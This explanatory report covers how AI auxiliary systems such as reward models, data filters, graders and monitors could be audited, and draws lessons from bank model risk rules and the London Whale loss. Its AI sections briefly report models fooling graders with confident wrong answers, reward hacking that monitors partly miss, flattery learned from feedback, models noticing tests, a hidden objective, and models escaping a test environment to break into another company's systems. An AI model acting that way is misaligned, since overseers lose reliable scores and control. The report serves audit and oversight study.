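# Extending AI audits to reward models, filters and other internal auxiliary systems

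## The systems behind a trained AI model

A chatbot reaches the public as one product, but the company that makes it also builds, buys or borrows a good deal of other software to develop and run it, much of it AI models. Some of this software picks the text the chatbot learns from. Some writes practice material, scores answers during training, grades tests, or screens what customers type once the product is on sale. The *training pipeline* is the sequence of steps, data and systems that turns raw text into a finished model. The *main model* is the model this pipeline produces, for release or for the company's own use. An *auxiliary system* is a model or automated rule that selects data for the main model, or scores, screens or monitors the main model, without being the product itself.

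Customers never see the auxiliary systems, and outside reviewers rarely do, but a mistake in one can change the main model, distort the evidence about it, or leave it unprotected in use. Following an imagined chatbot from start to finish shows what damage each system can do.

### From web text to release

The company begins with a copy of a large part of the public web, most of it spam, duplicates and boilerplate. A *data filter* takes in each document and outputs a decision to keep or drop it. Errors here change the main model, because it learns only from what the filter keeps. The rules can be quite crude. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes training data for models that operate a computer by typed commands. Its filters drop every response containing Chinese characters, and any prompt that shares a run of 14 words or word fragments with the test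 that will later measure the model. The second rule prevents the model from getting an inflated score by training on the test questions.

During training on the filtered text, the model predicts the next word billions of times. The resulting model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions, so the company needs examples of questions with good answers, which few people write for free. A *synthetic-data generator* takes in a document or a task description and outputs new training text. The main model learns the generator's mistakes along with its skills. The generator may belong to another developer (the terminal project used DeepSeek-V3.2, from a Chinese developer), and it is seldom used alone. *FineInstructions* (2026) turned web documents into question-and-answer pairs, used a small off-the-shelf judge model to score each pair from 1 to 5, and kept those that scored 4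 or higher. The judge therefore affected what the main model learned, though most people would not think to mention it if asked what the main model was made of.

The chatbot now answers questions, though not always in a way that people like. The standard remedy is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*:

1. The chatbot writes two or more answers to each of many prompts.
2. People read the answers and mark the one they prefer.
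3. The company trains a second model, the *reward model*, on those choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, higher for answers that people would probably prefer.
4. The chatbot answers many more prompts, the reward model scores every answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty for straying too far from its starting point keeps it from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well.

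If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is usually calculated as 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training in step 3 adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

After step 2, no person needs to look at an answer again. The chatbot learns from the reward model's prediction of human preferences, so errors in that prediction change the chatbot. If the people in step 2 preferred flattering answers, the reward model will score flattery highly and the chatbot will learn to flatter. OpenAI had to undo this fault in its GPT-4o model in 2025. AI can also replace the people in step 2. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) cites earlier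 work in which AI feedback replaced human preference labels at scale, and further work in which a model scored its own output.

For mathematics, code and other tasks with a checkable result, the company uses a *grader* in place of the reward model. The grader scores the chatbot's answer, or a record of a whole working session, and the score is used directly in training, so the grader's errors also change the main model. Some graders are ordinary software. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the score comes from the verifier for Dafny, a programming language in which a machine can check that a program meets its specification. Other graders are language models with a marking guide, and these are easier to fool. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that developers extensively use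 their own models as graders, and describe how a model in training fooled its grader by stating a wrong answer confidently.

A filter that selects training tasks can affect training even when the grader is sound. The Dafny project had a language model rate its practice tasks for difficulty and leaked answers, then used the ratings to filter them. On the harder selection, the average training score fell from 0.197 to 0.090, and the model did not keep its gains. The verifier still computed the score from the finished program, but the filter had changed which tasks the model was given.

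Before release, the company tests the chatbot on thousands of questions, too many for people to mark, so a *judge model* marks the answers against a marking guide. The judge's errors don't change the chatbot, but they can make a poor one look good or a good one look poor. The problem is worse if the company uses the same model to grade answers during training, because the judge will then pass the same wrong answers that it rewarded as a grader.

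Once the chatbot is on sale, a *safety classifier* takes in each customer's message or each draft reply and outputs a decision to let it through or block it. If it lets a dangerous request through or blocks a harmless one, the error affects only protection while the chatbot is in use. A *monitor* takes in a longer record, such as everything the model did while working on a company's computers, and outputs a flag for someone to review. Its errors usually affect only protection too. But developers also run monitors during training to catch the model cheating its graders. If a monitor misses the cheating then, the model is rewarded for it and learns to keep doing it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested its training monitors on known cheats and found that they reliably caught around 90%, according to Charnock and colleagues. People review only part of what such monitors flag.

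### Evaluation, validation and audit

People use several words for checking these systems, often loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as the general term for work that involves evaluation, verification or both. It defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true.

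In an *evaluation*, the builders of the imagined company's reward model set aside a thousand human choices and count how often the model agrees with them. *Validation*, in the sense banks use, requires people who did not build the system to check whether it does what it is meant to do and where it fails. They might test the reward model on long, polished, wrong answers, or question whether the thousand choices came from the right people. An *internal audit* checks whether the company followed its own rules, including whether anyone validated the reward model before training began and whether anyone acted on the findings. In an *external audit*, an outside body verifies the company's claims using access to non-public information.

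Developers do not always use these terms as defined above. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes "audit rounds" run every one to three days during training, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions across 147 practice environments. The team searched for attempts to read the grader's files and for suspiciously large numbers of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer was earning points. The work was careful, but the team was checking its own model, so it counts as evaluation. Brundage and colleagues would not accept a company's separate internal audit department as a substitute for outsiders either. They think such departments have some independence from the product teams, but not enough for anyone else to rely on.

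### What outsiders look at now

External evaluators mostly examine the main model from the outside. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user and that test periods rarely exceeded a few weeks. Evaluators rarely or never saw training data, the model's internals or even basic documents about training. The developers' own description is consistent with this. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, covers outside tests of dangerous capabilities and of the safeguards against them, and expressly excludes "broader AI auditing practices". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little agreement on what an external assessment should cover.

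*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) divides auditing work by level of access. A company's own teams audit training pipelines and datasets, trusted outside auditors assess documents and evaluation methods under controlled access, and independent researchers probe inputs and outputs.

Outside evaluators gained more access to AI companies' internal systems in 2026. In March, an employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research went into OpenAI after models there had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Audits Need Access, Data,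 and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), that visit was limited to three researchers, six days and seven questions agreed in advance, and the researchers could not query the main model involved and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Even so, most outside evaluations still consist of testing a version of the model through a remote connection, according to Charnock and colleagues in September 2026. The auxiliary systems that outsiders have examined are those used late in the pipeline. METR tested monitors, and a few specialist firms try to break the safeguards on released models. There are far fewer known examples for reward models, graders and data filters. Charnock and colleagues propose that on future visits evaluators test a random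 sample of training environments and ask whether model graders might collude with the model they grade.

### Right about a part, wrong about the company

Brundage and colleagues give a general reason to think the gap matters. An audit can be correct about what it examined and still mislead people about the company's overall risk. They call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways to make one.

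*Portfolio blindness* means auditing the most visible system and assuming the findings apply to the rest. Besides its public chatbot, the imagined company runs unfinished versions, special editions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than any customer gets. A clean report on the chatbot, though accurate, covers none of these other systems.

*Configuration drift* happens when the audited set-up differs from the one in use. The company may keep the same main model but replace its safety classifier, loosen a filter's threshold or connect a new tool. Any of these changes can affect what a malicious user gets out of the model.

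The paper's third heading, *non-compositional safety and security*, means that safe parts can add up to an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still help with it in pieces, inside an agent that strings together many small actions. Conversely, strong controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe.

A *boundary mismatch* occurs when auditors examine a well-defended public service while the company's training machines and stored models have weaker security. A thief who copies the model can run it without the classifiers, which makes the audit of those classifiers irrelevant.

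The argument rests on how AI companies are organised, not on a count of audits that went wrong, but the Hugging Face break-in illustrates it well. Charnock and colleagues note that although OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, the monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on the cybersecurity tests where the trouble began.

The paper names filters and classifiers among the things an auditor should examine, but it means those that screen a live product's inputs and outputs. Its account of abstraction errors does not list reward models, graders or training-data filters among the components that can mislead. The paper covers training mainly through the records an auditor can see. These are the company's own attestations at the lowest of its four levels of assurance, then samples of logs and portions of the training data, and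 the full data only above that. An auditor could work back from those records to a faulty reward model, but the scheme includes no instruction to look for one.

Testing only the main model can miss errors that come from a filter, a reward model or a grader. A developer might argue that thorough tests of the main model are enough, because every such error ends up there. This argument has some merit, and testing only the main model would certainly cost less, but it relies heavily on the tests. Behaviour that is visible halfway through training may not be visible by the end, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. During one stretch of training, the rate at which the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, which nonetheless showed a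 strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues report all of these cases. Goyal and colleagues cite a more directly relevant experiment, in which a team of auditors with access to a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only send the model questions did not.

Abstraction errors are also a reason to be careful about auditing the auxiliary systems one at a time. If a bad filter chose the prompts, auditors can learn little about the chatbot from a reward model that passes every test. The benefits of deeper access also do not always outweigh its drawbacks. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, extra queries and computing power helped a fairness audit more than access to the model's internals did, but internal access was decisive for catching a developer who falsifies the model's responses. The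 experiments varied access to the audited model, not to the systems that had trained it, so the results do not apply directly to auxiliary systems. They do suggest that the right depth of access depends on what the auditor is trying to find out.

A large developer may run hundreds of these systems, and some matter much more than others. Auditing them requires deciding which ones to check, who should check them, and how deeply.

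## How bank regulators oversee the models behind a decision

Banks had to oversee many connected models long before AI companies did. A large bank may use hundreds of statistical models to estimate who will repay a loan, which payments are fraudulent or how much the bank could lose in a bad week. Many of these models feed their results into others. *Model risk management* is the banking practice of controlling the harm from wrong or misused models. In outline, a bank lists its models, ranks them by how much depends on each, has people who did not build them check them, and keeps checking them while they are in use.

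The current American guidance is the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 26-2 after its Federal Reserve letter number. The Federal Reserve issued it on April 17, 2026, jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The basic procedure is much the same as in SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance it replaced.

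### One loan and the systems behind it

A hypothetical bank has $2 billion of personal loans outstanding. When a customer applies online, the bank's *credit-scoring model* estimates the probability that the customer will default (stop repaying) within two years. The bank lends if the estimate is below 9%. Several other systems supply the model with information or act alongside it.

| System | What it produces | A "model" under the 2026 guidance? |
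|---|---|---|
| Credit-scoring model | Probability of default within two years | Yes |
| Income model | Estimate of monthly income, from movements in the customer's bank account | Yes |
| Bureau score, bought from a credit bureau | A number that sums up the customer's borrowing history | Yes, as a vendor model |
| Fraud model | Probability that the applicant is using a false identity | Yes |
| Bankruptcy rule | Automatic refusal of anyone bankrupt in the past year | No, because it is a fixed rule |
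| Document reader, a language model | Employer and pay, copied from a photographed payslip | No, because it is generative AI |

An error in one of the systems that feed the credit-scoring model can change the bank's decision. Suppose the model calculates the probability of default as 1/(1 + e^(4 − 5*d*)), where *d* is the share of the customer's income that goes on debt payments. (A real formula would also use the bureau score and dozens of other inputs.) A customer who earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,500 of it to lenders has a *d* of 0.375 and a default probability of 10.7%, so the bank refuses the loan. Now suppose the income model mistakes a monthly transfer of $1,000 from the customer's own savings for pay. Income becomes $5,000 and *d* falls to 0.30. The formula still works as its developers intended, but it now gives a probability of 7.6%, and the bank lends.

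### Deciding what counts, and listing it

The bank first has to decide which of its systems are models. The three agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and fixed rules or software with no such theory behind them. (The exclusion does not cover every model that happens to live in a spreadsheet, as did part of the risk model involved in JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss.)

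The bankruptcy rule therefore falls outside the definition, although a refusal under it is just as final as one based on the score. The document reader is excluded because the agencies, in a footnote, leave generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out a series of actions with some independence) out of scope as "novel and rapidly evolving". They add in the same footnote that a bank's general risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything not covered. The bank still has to consider the document reader, but the agencies give it no specific procedure for doing so.

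The four systems that do count as models go into the *model inventory*, a maintained list of all models in use or development, with the information needed to understand their risks. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe such a list as common industry practice. They let the bank decide how much detail to include, as long as the list supports risk management for each model and for all of them together.

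A useful entry for the income model would give its owner, purpose, data source, known weaknesses and last validation date, as well as every model that uses the income model's output. Without that last item, an employee could improve the income model for some other purpose and never learn that the credit score depended on it. The 2011 guidance suggested that banks record each model's underlying components, including other models, and the source of its inputs. The 2026 version has no list of suggested fields.

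### How much depends on each model

The bank next judges each model's *materiality*, which depends on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions, and the bank can often measure it, for example by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. The agencies generally regard a model as riskier if the bank uses it to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risks.

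The credit-scoring model is clearly material, since the bank uses it to decide who gets a share of $2 billion. A model that predicts how many customers will visit each branch is probably not material. For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than identify it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. If managers began using the visitor forecasts to decide which branches to close, the bank would need to rank that model again.

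The agencies use *inherent risk* to describe how likely a model is to be wrong, which materiality does not measure. Inherent risk rises with a model's complexity, the number and importance of its assumptions, and problems in its data. Overall risk depends on both inherent risk and materiality, so a simple formula that decides billions of dollars of lending may need more attention than a complex one that schedules staff. Many banks use these judgements to sort models into risk classes called *tiers*, which determine how deep the review goes. The American guidance has no standard set of tiers.

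Feeder models are hard to rank by materiality. Every loan decision uses the income model's output, even though the model never approves or refuses anyone and a manager might reasonably describe it as a convenience that saves customers from filling in a box. The agencies have no explicit rule that a feeder takes on the materiality of the model it feeds, but roughly the same conclusion follows because exposure depends on how much an output matters to business decisions. A bank that looks only at what each model decides directly will rank the income model too low.

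### The three parts of validation

Validation, the check by people other than the developers, generally comes before the model's first use. If an urgent business need forces the bank to start earlier, the agencies advise it to tell those affected about the model's limitations and add controls, such as a limit on how much staff may rely on the model. One of validation's three parts continues for as long as the model is in use.

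**Conceptual soundness** concerns the model's design. The validators of the credit-scoring model read the developers' documents and test results and question the design choices. They check whether two years was a sensible period and whether the past loans in the development data resemble the loans the bank makes now. If nearly all the earlier borrowers had salaried jobs, the model may do badly with people who drive for delivery apps. For the income model, the validators would closely examine the assumption that regular payments into an account are wages. Checking a few dozen real accounts would soon reveal savings transfers that the model counts as wages.

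A complicated model may have no theory that a person can usefully check line by line. In that case, the agencies suggest other evidence, such as measures of which inputs drive the output or a comparison with a different model built for the same job.

**Outcomes analysis** compares what the model predicted with what happened. Suppose the bank made 10,000 loans with an average predicted default probability of 5%, so it expected about 500 defaults, but 650 borrowers defaulted. If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, chance would typically move the count by about √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 22. The excess of 150 is nearly seven times that, which would be far too large to attribute to chance. But borrowers do not default independently, because a recession can put thousands of them in financial difficulty at once. Validators therefore need to check economic conditions before they conclude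 that the model is at fault.

The comparison has two further weaknesses. The bank learns outcomes only for people it lent to, so if the model wrongly refuses reliable customers, the mistake does not appear in the figures. Outcomes also arrive slowly, since a two-year prediction takes two years to check. Before launch, validators therefore test the model on old loans that the developers did not use to build it, preferably including some from a later period. The income model is much easier to check, because the bank can ask a sample of customers for tax documents and compare the numbers within weeks.

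**Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still works as products, customers, data and markets change. If the bank starts advertising to students, a score that worked well on middle-aged homeowners may not work on the new applicants. By tracking who applies and how the scores are distributed, staff can notice this long before any student defaults. The bank may then apply an *overlay*, a manual correction such as adding two percentage points to every student's default probability. It may also recalibrate the model or build a new one.

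The agencies point out that an accurate model can still carry high risk if the bank misapplies it. The personal-loan score might pass all three parts of validation and still work poorly for mortgages, so a bank should analyse that new use before adopting it.

### People who can get a model changed

A bank could carry out each of these checks and ignore the results. The safeguard against this is *effective challenge*, which is criticism by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. An inexperienced validator may not think to ask about savings transfers, and one whose bonus depends on the number of loans may prefer not to ask. If a validator lacks standing, the bank may launch the model despite their questions.

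The 2011 and 2026 texts differ on independence. Under SR 11-7, validators were generally supposed to have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. The 2026 guidance still requires "sufficient independence" for effective challenge, and mentions the conflict of interest that can arise between development and validation teams. But it makes the quality of validation depend on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". This is sensible for a bank where few people understand the models, but it makes an examiner's job harder, because judging whether a review was rigorous can take much longer than checking an organisation chart.

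Internal auditors check the process but generally do not recalculate default rates or repeat the validators' tests. At the imagined bank, they would ask whether the income model was in the inventory, whether its validation finished before launch, and whether anyone fixed the problem with savings transfers. The Federal Reserve and other bank regulators describe this role for banks that include internal audit in their model risk management, but do not require every bank to do so.

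### Models that the bank cannot open

The credit bureau will probably not show the bank the code behind its score, or the data and method used to develop it. The agencies recognise this but still consider their principles applicable. They advise the bank to learn what it can about a vendor model's design, development data and performance, to compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, and to keep monitoring it. The bank may validate the model itself or hire an outside party to do so. If it adapts the model, it should document, justify and evaluate the changes.

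A bank can test a lot about a credit bureau's score without seeing the code. It could take 50,000 past customers, look up the score each had when they applied, and see whether default rates fall steadily as scores rise. It could do this separately for young customers, recent immigrants and the self-employed. The results would show how well the score had worked for the bank's own borrowers, but not why it worked, so they would give little warning of how it might fail with a kind of borrower the bank had never served. The bank would also want notice whenever the bureau changed the formula, because earlier test results might not apply to the new version.

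SR 11-7 also advised banks to plan for losing a vendor's model, for instance if the vendor went out of business. The regulators are now revising their broader advice on outside suppliers. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced a draft on September 11, and its *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced on November 13 that the public would have more time to respond.

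### Several sound models, one bad decision

The imagined bank's income and fraud models use the same record of account transactions. Suppose the company that supplies the record changes how it labels transfers. The income model starts to overestimate pay, and the fraud model, which uses steady pay as a sign that an applicant is a real person, rates the same applicants as less likely to be fraudulent.

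If each of two models misses 10% of bad applications and their errors are independent, both will miss the same bad application 1% of the time. If a shared fault in the data causes all the errors, both could miss the same bad application up to 10% of the time. Separate validation reports could be correct about each model and still leave managers far too optimistic about how well the two work together.

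The agencies advise banks to assess *aggregate risk* as well as the risk of each model. Aggregate risk comes from interactions and dependencies between models, reliance on the same assumptions, data or methods, and anything else that could damage several models at once. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar problem for AI companies, in which components that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. The banking guidance lists the sources of aggregate risk but gives no formula or test for measuring it. A bank has to begin with an inventory that records which models share data and which models use the outputs of others.

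### What changed between 2011 and 2026

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that put the new guidance into effect for national banks, rescinded more than the 2011 text. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, which would have covered the imagined bank's score directly. The main differences between the old and new guidance are these:

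| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that applies theories, techniques and assumptions to produce estimates | A *complex* quantitative method that applies theories to produce estimates |
| Fixed rules and simple arithmetic | No express exclusion | Excluded |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Banks it mainly concerns | Banks generally, though the FDIC applied it mainly to those with at least $1 billion in assets | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
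| Review of models in use | At least once a year for each model | Timing depends on the model and its use |
| Consequence of departing from it | No such statement in the text | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

The agencies generally leave banks below the $30 billion line to their own risk management. But they say the guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complicated models, or activities beyond ordinary community banking.

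There are good arguments for a narrower definition. If a bank treats every spreadsheet as a model, its validators have less time for more important models. The OCC (2026) said it wanted to reduce unnecessary burden and promote risk-based examinations. In 2025, it had already told community banks that the old guidance did not require them to validate models every year, which suggests that some had thought it did.

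Excluding fixed rules is harder to defend where banks use them for important tasks. Banks have long used automatic rules to flag suspicious payments. In their *Request for Information and Comment* (2021), the OCC, Federal Reserve Board, FDIC, NCUA and FinCEN asked how far the model risk principles helped banks to comply with laws on money laundering and sanctions. The OCC has now rescinded its bulletin on that request and the accompanying joint statement. Under the 2026 definition, a statistical model that scores payments for suspicion is a model, while a fixed list of amounts and countries that does the same job generally is not. Yet a list with an extra zero in one of its amounts could miss as much crime as a faulty statistical model.

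### Advice, with no penalty for ignoring it

US regulators recommend this procedure but do not require it. The agencies state in SR 26-2 that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. If the imagined bank keeps no inventory and never validates its income model, an examiner cannot criticize it for ignoring the guidance.

An examiner can still object to the consequences. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) explains that examiners will criticize a bank when insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or to violations of law. If the unchecked income model led the bank into reckless lending, regulators could act on the lending, but they would be stepping in much later and would have more to prove.

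The statement changes less than it may appear to. SR 11-7 was also guidance, and under rules the agencies adopted in 2021, their examiners may not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. The difference is that this limit now appears on the first page of the model risk guidance itself.

How readily regulators should criticize banks in general has also become a political dispute. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged the regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks. The senator worried that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

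### AI in the banks, under another name

When the agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2, they promised to ask the public "in the near future" about model risk management and banks' use of AI. They do not appear to have done so yet. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The OCC's list of its *2026 bulletins* (2026) runs to December 2 and includes no such request. The omission is fairly strong evidence, because the OCC (2021) announced the agencies' previous request for information on AI in a bulletin.

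OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of November 4, introduced a framework for OCC examiners reviewing how banks use "super intelligence". Following an executive order, the OCC uses this term for everything it used to call artificial intelligence, even a chatbot that answers questions about overdraft fees.

The framework's sixteen components range from data governance and cybersecurity to testing and internal audit. Its main principle is that controls could grow stronger as the consequences of failure or misuse grow. The OCC tells examiners that classification may depend on those consequences, how much agency the bank has given the system, and how closely people supervise it, rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal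 drafts.

SR 26-2 would exclude that simple agent both because it is a set of fixed rules and because it is agentic AI. The examiners' framework is based on what a system can do to the bank and its customers, which seems a better starting point for software that acts by itself.

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists factors a bank may use to classify each application of AI, including whether anyone can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data is, how autonomously the system acts, what permissions it has, and which other systems depend on it. The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting applications into risk tiers.

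The imagined bank's document reader would get a mixed result on these factors. It only copies numbers from a payslip and cannot move money. But if the bank passes those numbers straight to the credit-scoring model, a misread decimal point could lead it to approve a loan it would otherwise refuse. An examiner might ask whether an employee checks the numbers first, how often the reader makes mistakes, and whether the bank tests it again when the supplier updates the underlying language model. Morrison Foerster notes that the scope, frequency and independence of checks may need to change for AI that gives different answers to the same question or that its supplier updates continuously. Data governance may extend to material that AI creates, including logs, feedback and synthetic data.

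The framework lists considerations for examiners. According to Morrison Foerster, it sets no expectations or enforceable requirements for banks. It could still influence what banks do, since a bank that knows what examiners will ask will probably prepare answers.

Regulators had begun asking such questions before November. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators were asking banks about AI during routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators published questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them well below the $30 billion threshold.

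### Stricter rules in Canada, Britain and the European Union

Canada has chosen a wider scope. Its Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published a new version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on May 1, 2027. The 2017 version covers only deposit-taking institutions. The new one also covers insurers, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning methods. The office expects institutions to identify and track all models in use or recently retired, rate their risk, and match the intensity of oversight to that risk. If the imagined bank were in Canada, it would probably have to include its document reader in the inventory along with the credit score.

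The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks in Britain, set out five principles in its supervisory statement SS1/23. They cover model identification and classification, governance, model development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. The statement took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with internal models.

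SS1/23 defines a model more broadly than the American guidance does, because it allows a model's output to be qualitative as well as quantitative. The British regulator also expects banks to consider applying relevant controls to complex fixed rules that materially affect business decisions. This might include a chain of two hundred lending rules, though it is very unlikely to include a one-line bankruptcy rule. Each bank must make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, so that the regulator knows whom to contact when a model goes wrong.

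The Canadian and British documents set out supervisors' expectations and are not statutes, but unlike the American document, neither includes a promise that non-compliance will bring no criticism.

The European Union goes further for the internal models that banks use to calculate capital for credit risk. Banks must hold enough capital to absorb losses, and the amount depends on how risky their loans are. A bank can use standard risk weights from the regulation or estimate some of the risks with its own models. Using its own models may let it hold less capital, which gives it a reason to prefer optimistic ones. Article 143 of the Capital Requirements Regulation therefore requires a bank to get its supervisor's permission before it uses these models or makes any material change to them.

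The regulation sets several conditions that resemble the American advice but are legally binding. The bank must validate its models and compare predicted with actual default rates for each grade of borrower. Internal audit or a similar independent unit must review the rating systems at least once a year. The estimates must also play an essential role in the bank's credit decisions, so that it cannot use one model to report low risk to the regulator and a more accurate one to decide on loans.

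Commission Regulation 529/2014 defined a material change partly by its effect on *risk-weighted exposures*, the loan amounts after adjustment for risk. A bank needed permission for a change that cut its group's total for credit risk by 1.5% or more, or the total covered by the affected rating system by 15% or more. If a group had €100 billion of risk-weighted exposures, with €4 billion covered by a personal-loan model, the thresholds were €1.5 billion and €600 million, so a change to that model would reach the second threshold first. For smaller changes, the bank only had to notify the supervisor, in some cases before making them.

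American capital rules have also required the largest banks to get approval for internal capital models through a process separate from SR 26-2. In both places, the approval is for models that set capital. The same bank can generally launch a new fraud or marketing model without its supervisor's approval.

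## How well bank model oversight has worked

The public evidence on how well bank model oversight has worked is uneven. Investigators have documented one failure in great detail, and economists have tested the models that some banks use to calculate their own capital requirements. Hardly anything is public about the errors that validators catch.

### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which work somewhat like insurance against companies defaulting. The traders worked in London for the bank's Chief Investment Office, whose main job was to manage about $350 billion of excess deposits. The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The subcommittee's staff collected nearly 90,000 documents and used a report by the bank's own task force. That report's views on senior management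 deserve some caution because its chief author reported directly to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as Fortune's *JPMorgan's London Whale review* (2013) pointed out.

The bank set a limit on the office's *value at risk* (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day in ordinary markets. Losses should exceed the estimate on about five trading days in every hundred. The limit was $95 million for the office and $125 million for the whole bank.

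The office's traders and risk staff thought, with some justification, that the existing VaR model was too cautious. Losses should have exceeded its estimate 12 or 13 times a year, but Patrick Hagan, the analyst who built the replacement, told the subcommittee that this had not happened once in the previous year. The office also wanted lower estimates because JPMorgan had ordered it to reduce its *risk-weighted assets*, the total that sets a bank's capital requirement. In December 2011, the head of trading, Javier Martin-Artajo, sent a plan to cut that total by $13 billion, including $7 billion from changing models.

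The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, was less than a year old at this point, and JPMorgan already had most of the processes it called for. The bank sorted models into tiers. A Model Review Group in the risk division had to approve each VaR model, and JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described this group as independent. Hagan, by contrast, worked with the traders and reported to Martin-Artajo. He had never designed a VaR model before and had about two months to finish this one. The guidance allowed a trading unit to build its own model, but that made the independent check more important.

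On January 16, 2012, the office exceeded its VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit. The breach lasted four days. Dimon and the chief risk officer then raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, by which time staff expected the new model to lower its VaR. Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The bank's task force later found some evidence that this pressure had hurried the reviewers and may have made them more willing to overlook flaws.

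The reviewers approved the model on January 30. The office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions had not changed.

The reviewers provided some **effective challenge**. They noticed that staff calculated VaR by hand on spreadsheets, called the process "error prone", and asked for plans to fix this and other problems. But they approved the model without setting dates for the plans, and the office never completed them. The OCC later judged that the plans contained essential requirements that the bank should have met before using the model.

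The check on **conceptual soundness** was weaker. Hagan wrote that the model was conservative and would generally produce higher VaR than the old one. It produced lower VaR, and the subcommittee found no sign that the reviewers asked why. Hagan admitted that he could not explain the difference because he had never fully understood the old model.

For **outcomes analysis**, the reviewers did only limited tests against past results because the office lacked the data for more. The bank normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months, but according to the task force, the reviewers did not compare the two sets of results this time.

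**Ongoing monitoring** should have caught the problems that followed. Hagan ran the model himself, often spending hours a day entering data into spreadsheets, and had added a component that nobody had approved. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes a formula error that lowered the reported VaR. According to Forensic Legibility, an anonymous collection of case studies, the formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, dividing the one-point change by the average, 2.5%, gives a movement of 40%, but dividing by the sum, 5%, gives only 20%. The task force thought the error had probably halved the model's measure of volatility. Hagan did not notice the faulty results until April or May.

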